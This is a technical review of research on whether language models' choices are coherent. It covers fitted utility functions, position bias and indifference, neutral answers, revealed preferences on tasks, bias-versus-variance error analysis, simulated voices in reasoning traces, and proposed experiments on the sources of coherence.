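Researchers have tested language models for several of the properties covered by coherence theorems, such as having no preference cycles and choosing consistently between lotteries. Large models pass many of these tests, at least when the questions are simple and the answers short. But nearly all the tests examine the output of a whole network, so they show little about how its parts came to produce it.

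### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, with "A" and "B" as the only allowed answers. Because answers can vary between runs, they usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

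They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If both variances are 1, a difference of 1 between the means gives a probability of 76%, and a difference of 2 gives 92%. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, a single list of utilities could easily fail to predict choices that the researchers held back from the fitting. The predictions became more accurate as models grew larger.

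Cycles also became rarer, falling below 1% in the largest models. A model that answered by coin toss would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three outcomes are cycles.

Mazeika and colleagues tested expected utility by including lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They compared the fitted utility of each lottery with the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes, and the gap was smaller in more capable models. The scale of these utilities comes from the randomness in the model's answers, so an expected-utility maximiser could fail the test if its choices among lotteries fit a different scale. A small gap is therefore better evidence for coherence than a large gap would be against it.

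In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models and four subject areas. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the held-out choices, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject.

### Order, indifference and wording

When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o either $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. They conclude that the model represents indifference by always answering "A". Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into an even split, and the utilities then fit many models' choices better.

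GPT-4o would give the same answers if it had a habit of favouring the first option that outweighed small differences in utility. It might also have a preferential gap between the car and the money. As with Thornley's egg and wedding album, one could test for indifference by adding a few dollars at a time to the $3,000. If the model still answers "A" in both orders over a wide range of amounts, indifference does not explain the answers.

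A model's measured preferences can change a great deal when it is allowed to give a neutral answer. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) used rating scales to repeat the comparison between countries. GPT-4o ranked the countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but rated lives equally on a five-point scale that had one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that the choice depends on the circumstances. On questions about stated preferences, between 48% and 100% of answers were neutral, depending on the model. "Equal" is compatible with a complete ranking, but "it depends" may reflect a preferential gap or missing information. Forced choices cannot distinguish these cases, so they cannot establish that a model's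 preferences are complete.

Superficial changes in wording matter less. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, phrasing, punctuation and labels of their questions, the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained strongly correlated across the versions. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, varied the outcomes instead. They reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

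In one test, models chose between outcomes and 30 fixed statements. Each of 100 outcomes had seven versions, from worst to best, and every version was compared with every statement. A series of seven passed if the model chose each better version at least as often as any worse one against the same statement. Across 16 model configurations, 59.5% of the series passed on average. But when the models chose directly between two versions of the same outcome, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time.

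Not all of the other 40% of the series contain preference cycles. A series fails the test if the model chooses one version over the fixed statement 90% of the time and a better version only 80% of the time, even though it prefers both to the fixed statement. The test can also be too easy, because a model that ignores the improvements and always picks the same side passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, and its average choices hardly changed from the worst version to the best.

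The pass rate did not rise steadily with size in the GPT-5.4 family:

| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three, but it raised the rate for Opus 4.6 by only four percentage points and lowered it for GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. In about 95% of cases, knowing how good a version was helped predict choices that Ajayi and colleagues had held out. A single ranking can therefore predict most choices between very different outcomes while missing many small improvements.

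### Choices that models have to carry out

Answering a question about preferences has no consequences for a model. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to perform the one they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles in their choices, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate.

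Part of this trend comes from models that favour options in one position. When Wang and colleagues excluded the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For professional tasks, the correlation after a similar exclusion was only −0.25. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all models because they consider cycles incoherent even if position bias causes them. Mazeika and colleagues instead treat the same bias as indifference and average it out. How much coherence improves with capability therefore depends partly on which treatment is right.

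Utilities that fit a model's answers to choice questions well also may not guide its other behaviour. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked models for their probability estimates and decisions under uncertainty, and looked for the costs that would best explain the decisions. Wang and colleagues report that this study found only moderate internal coherence.

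*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines numerical judgments that models make on behalf of a person after reading about that person's preferences. It tests whether one stable utility in dollars could reproduce the average judgments, and finds them inconsistent. The test assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same, so judgments that fail it could still fit a different utility function.

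### Errors that differ from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied longer tasks and asked whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time. They ran the same trained model repeatedly on each task and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter. Suppose the correct answer is 0. A model that always answers 2 has a squared error of 4, all from bias. A model that answers 2 or −2 with equal chance has the same squared error, but all from variance. If a model answers 0 or 4 with equal chance, its squared bias and variance are both 4.

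The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, which gives 0, 1 and 1/2 in these examples. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version for probabilities, but other versions gave similar results. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on software repairs and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. They usually took at least 30 samples per question.

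Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although both groups were about equally accurate.

Model size had mixed effects on error-incoherence. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, it fell with size on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser step by step as it minimised a simple function. Bias and variance were both lower in larger transformers, but bias fell much faster with size.

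When o4-mini answered science questions, averaging E answers reduced the variance to about 1/E of its original size and left the bias unchanged. If squared bias and variance start out equal, averaging four answers would lower error-incoherence (the share of error that comes from variance) from 50% to 20%, and averaging 32 would lower it to about 3%. An agent that acts in the world often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

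High variance is not the same as violating the expected-utility axioms. A model that always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no variance, yet no utility function fits its choices. A model that is indifferent between two actions may choose either at random without violating any axiom, even if a designer would count one of them as an error. If a model perfectly maximised the wrong utility function, all its errors would be bias.

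Researchers can separate noise from incoherence by testing axioms that allow for random choice. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, test such axioms using the probabilities that a network assigns to possible answers. For example, a model that is indifferent between two options and has no position bias should give each option's label a probability of one half.

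Hägele and colleagues also argue that coherent optimisers should be hard to produce, because systems that optimise a fixed loss are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible dynamical systems. Systems that add numbers correctly are just as rare in this sense, and training produces them. The argument is stronger for long tasks, where small deviations accumulate unless something corrects them.

### Simulated voices under a reward for correct answers

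Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can correct some errors within a single run. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models do this partly by simulating a conversation among several points of view.

Researchers collected reasoning texts on 8,262 problems and used another language model to look for conversational behaviour in them. With length held constant, texts by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than texts by DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reasoning training. They were also 21 points more likely to contain shifts in perspective and 19 points more likely to contain reconciliation of conflicting views.

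The judging model also estimated how many voices each text contained. On transcripts of human debates without speaker labels, its estimates correlated at 0.86 with the true number of speakers. This shows that the model can tell real speakers apart, but not that reasoning texts contain distinct voices.

Kim and colleagues then changed the internal activity of a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 while it solved arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They identified a feature that is active at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Strengthening it raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening it also made the model check its results more often, so the gain may come partly from checking and not from the conversation itself.

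In another experiment, they trained a model with three billion parameters on such puzzles. Correct answers made up 90% of the reward and correct formatting the other 10%. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Question-and-answer exchanges and conflicts between perspectives became more common, although the reward did not depend on them, while reconciliation hardly increased.

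Models' initial training affected how fast they learned during reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues first trained some models on dialogues and others on monologues, using the same problems and correct answers. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, a Llama model that began with dialogues had reached 40% accuracy, compared with about 18% for one that began with monologues. The monologue model might have been stuck at a worse solution, but 150 steps are too few to tell.

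The simulated voices are patterns in the text, all written by the same weights, so they are not components in the sense used here. No voice has its own reward, because the reward depends on the final answer. Training therefore selected a way of writing that led to correct answers, much as it selected one of two characters in the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues. A later voice can respond to an earlier one because the model reads its own text, which gives it memory within a single answer. The surprise feature is closer to a component because it is an internal pattern that affects the output, but Kim and colleagues did not trace how training had produced it.

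### Testing for selection among the parts

The experiments on modular addition showed that circuits compete during training, but coherent preferences need not come from competition between parts that promote different outcomes. A model could acquire them by imitating people, most of whom prefer more money to less. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians. The utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while the correlation between those for Sanders and Donald Trump was 0.13. The same weights can therefore produce very different preferences, depending on whom the model imitates.

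Imitation would also explain why Ajayi and colleagues found the lowest pass rates on religion and personal freedom, topics people disagree about. Their results for GLM-4.5 suggest that later training matters too. A version trained only to predict text passed 10.1% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. But they scored the first version from token probabilities, so the two figures may not be comparable.

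A shared loss can also shape preferences directly. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model on 10,196 choices to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the new preferences carried over to other questions. Such training does not require any component to have preferences of its own. Written reasoning may explain some of the gains in the GPT-5.4 family, but not the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found in single-letter answers.

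Measurements inside the network could help to separate these explanations. Mazeika and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal states, with greater accuracy in larger models. This shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it to choose. More decisive tests would change the training or the network:

| Possible source of coherence | Test | Supporting result |
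|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Train similar networks on text by people who agree or disagree about values | Coherence depends on agreement in the text |
| Shared loss | Keep the text the same but vary which choices the loss compares | Trade-offs match only where the loss compares them |
| Written reasoning | Remove or replace the reasoning before the answer | Choices become less coherent |
| Selection among parts | Find circuits that favour different outcomes early in training, then strengthen or weaken one and continue | The altered head start changes which circuit gains influence and how the network chooses |

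Coherent choice may have more than one source, since selection among components would itself operate through the loss. The last test also requires following the same circuits through training, because a circuit may change which choices it promotes instead of losing influence to another circuit. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) is a possible starting point. It transfers beliefs between checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) and measures preference coherence with 12,500 comparisons among 500 concepts.

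Researchers could also increase the utility that a network internally represents for one outcome and see which choices change. If the outcome becomes more attractive by the same amount in every kind of decision, the network probably uses one ranking throughout. If it becomes more attractive in only some kinds of decision, separate components may control different decisions, even if their choices looked coherent in ordinary tests.
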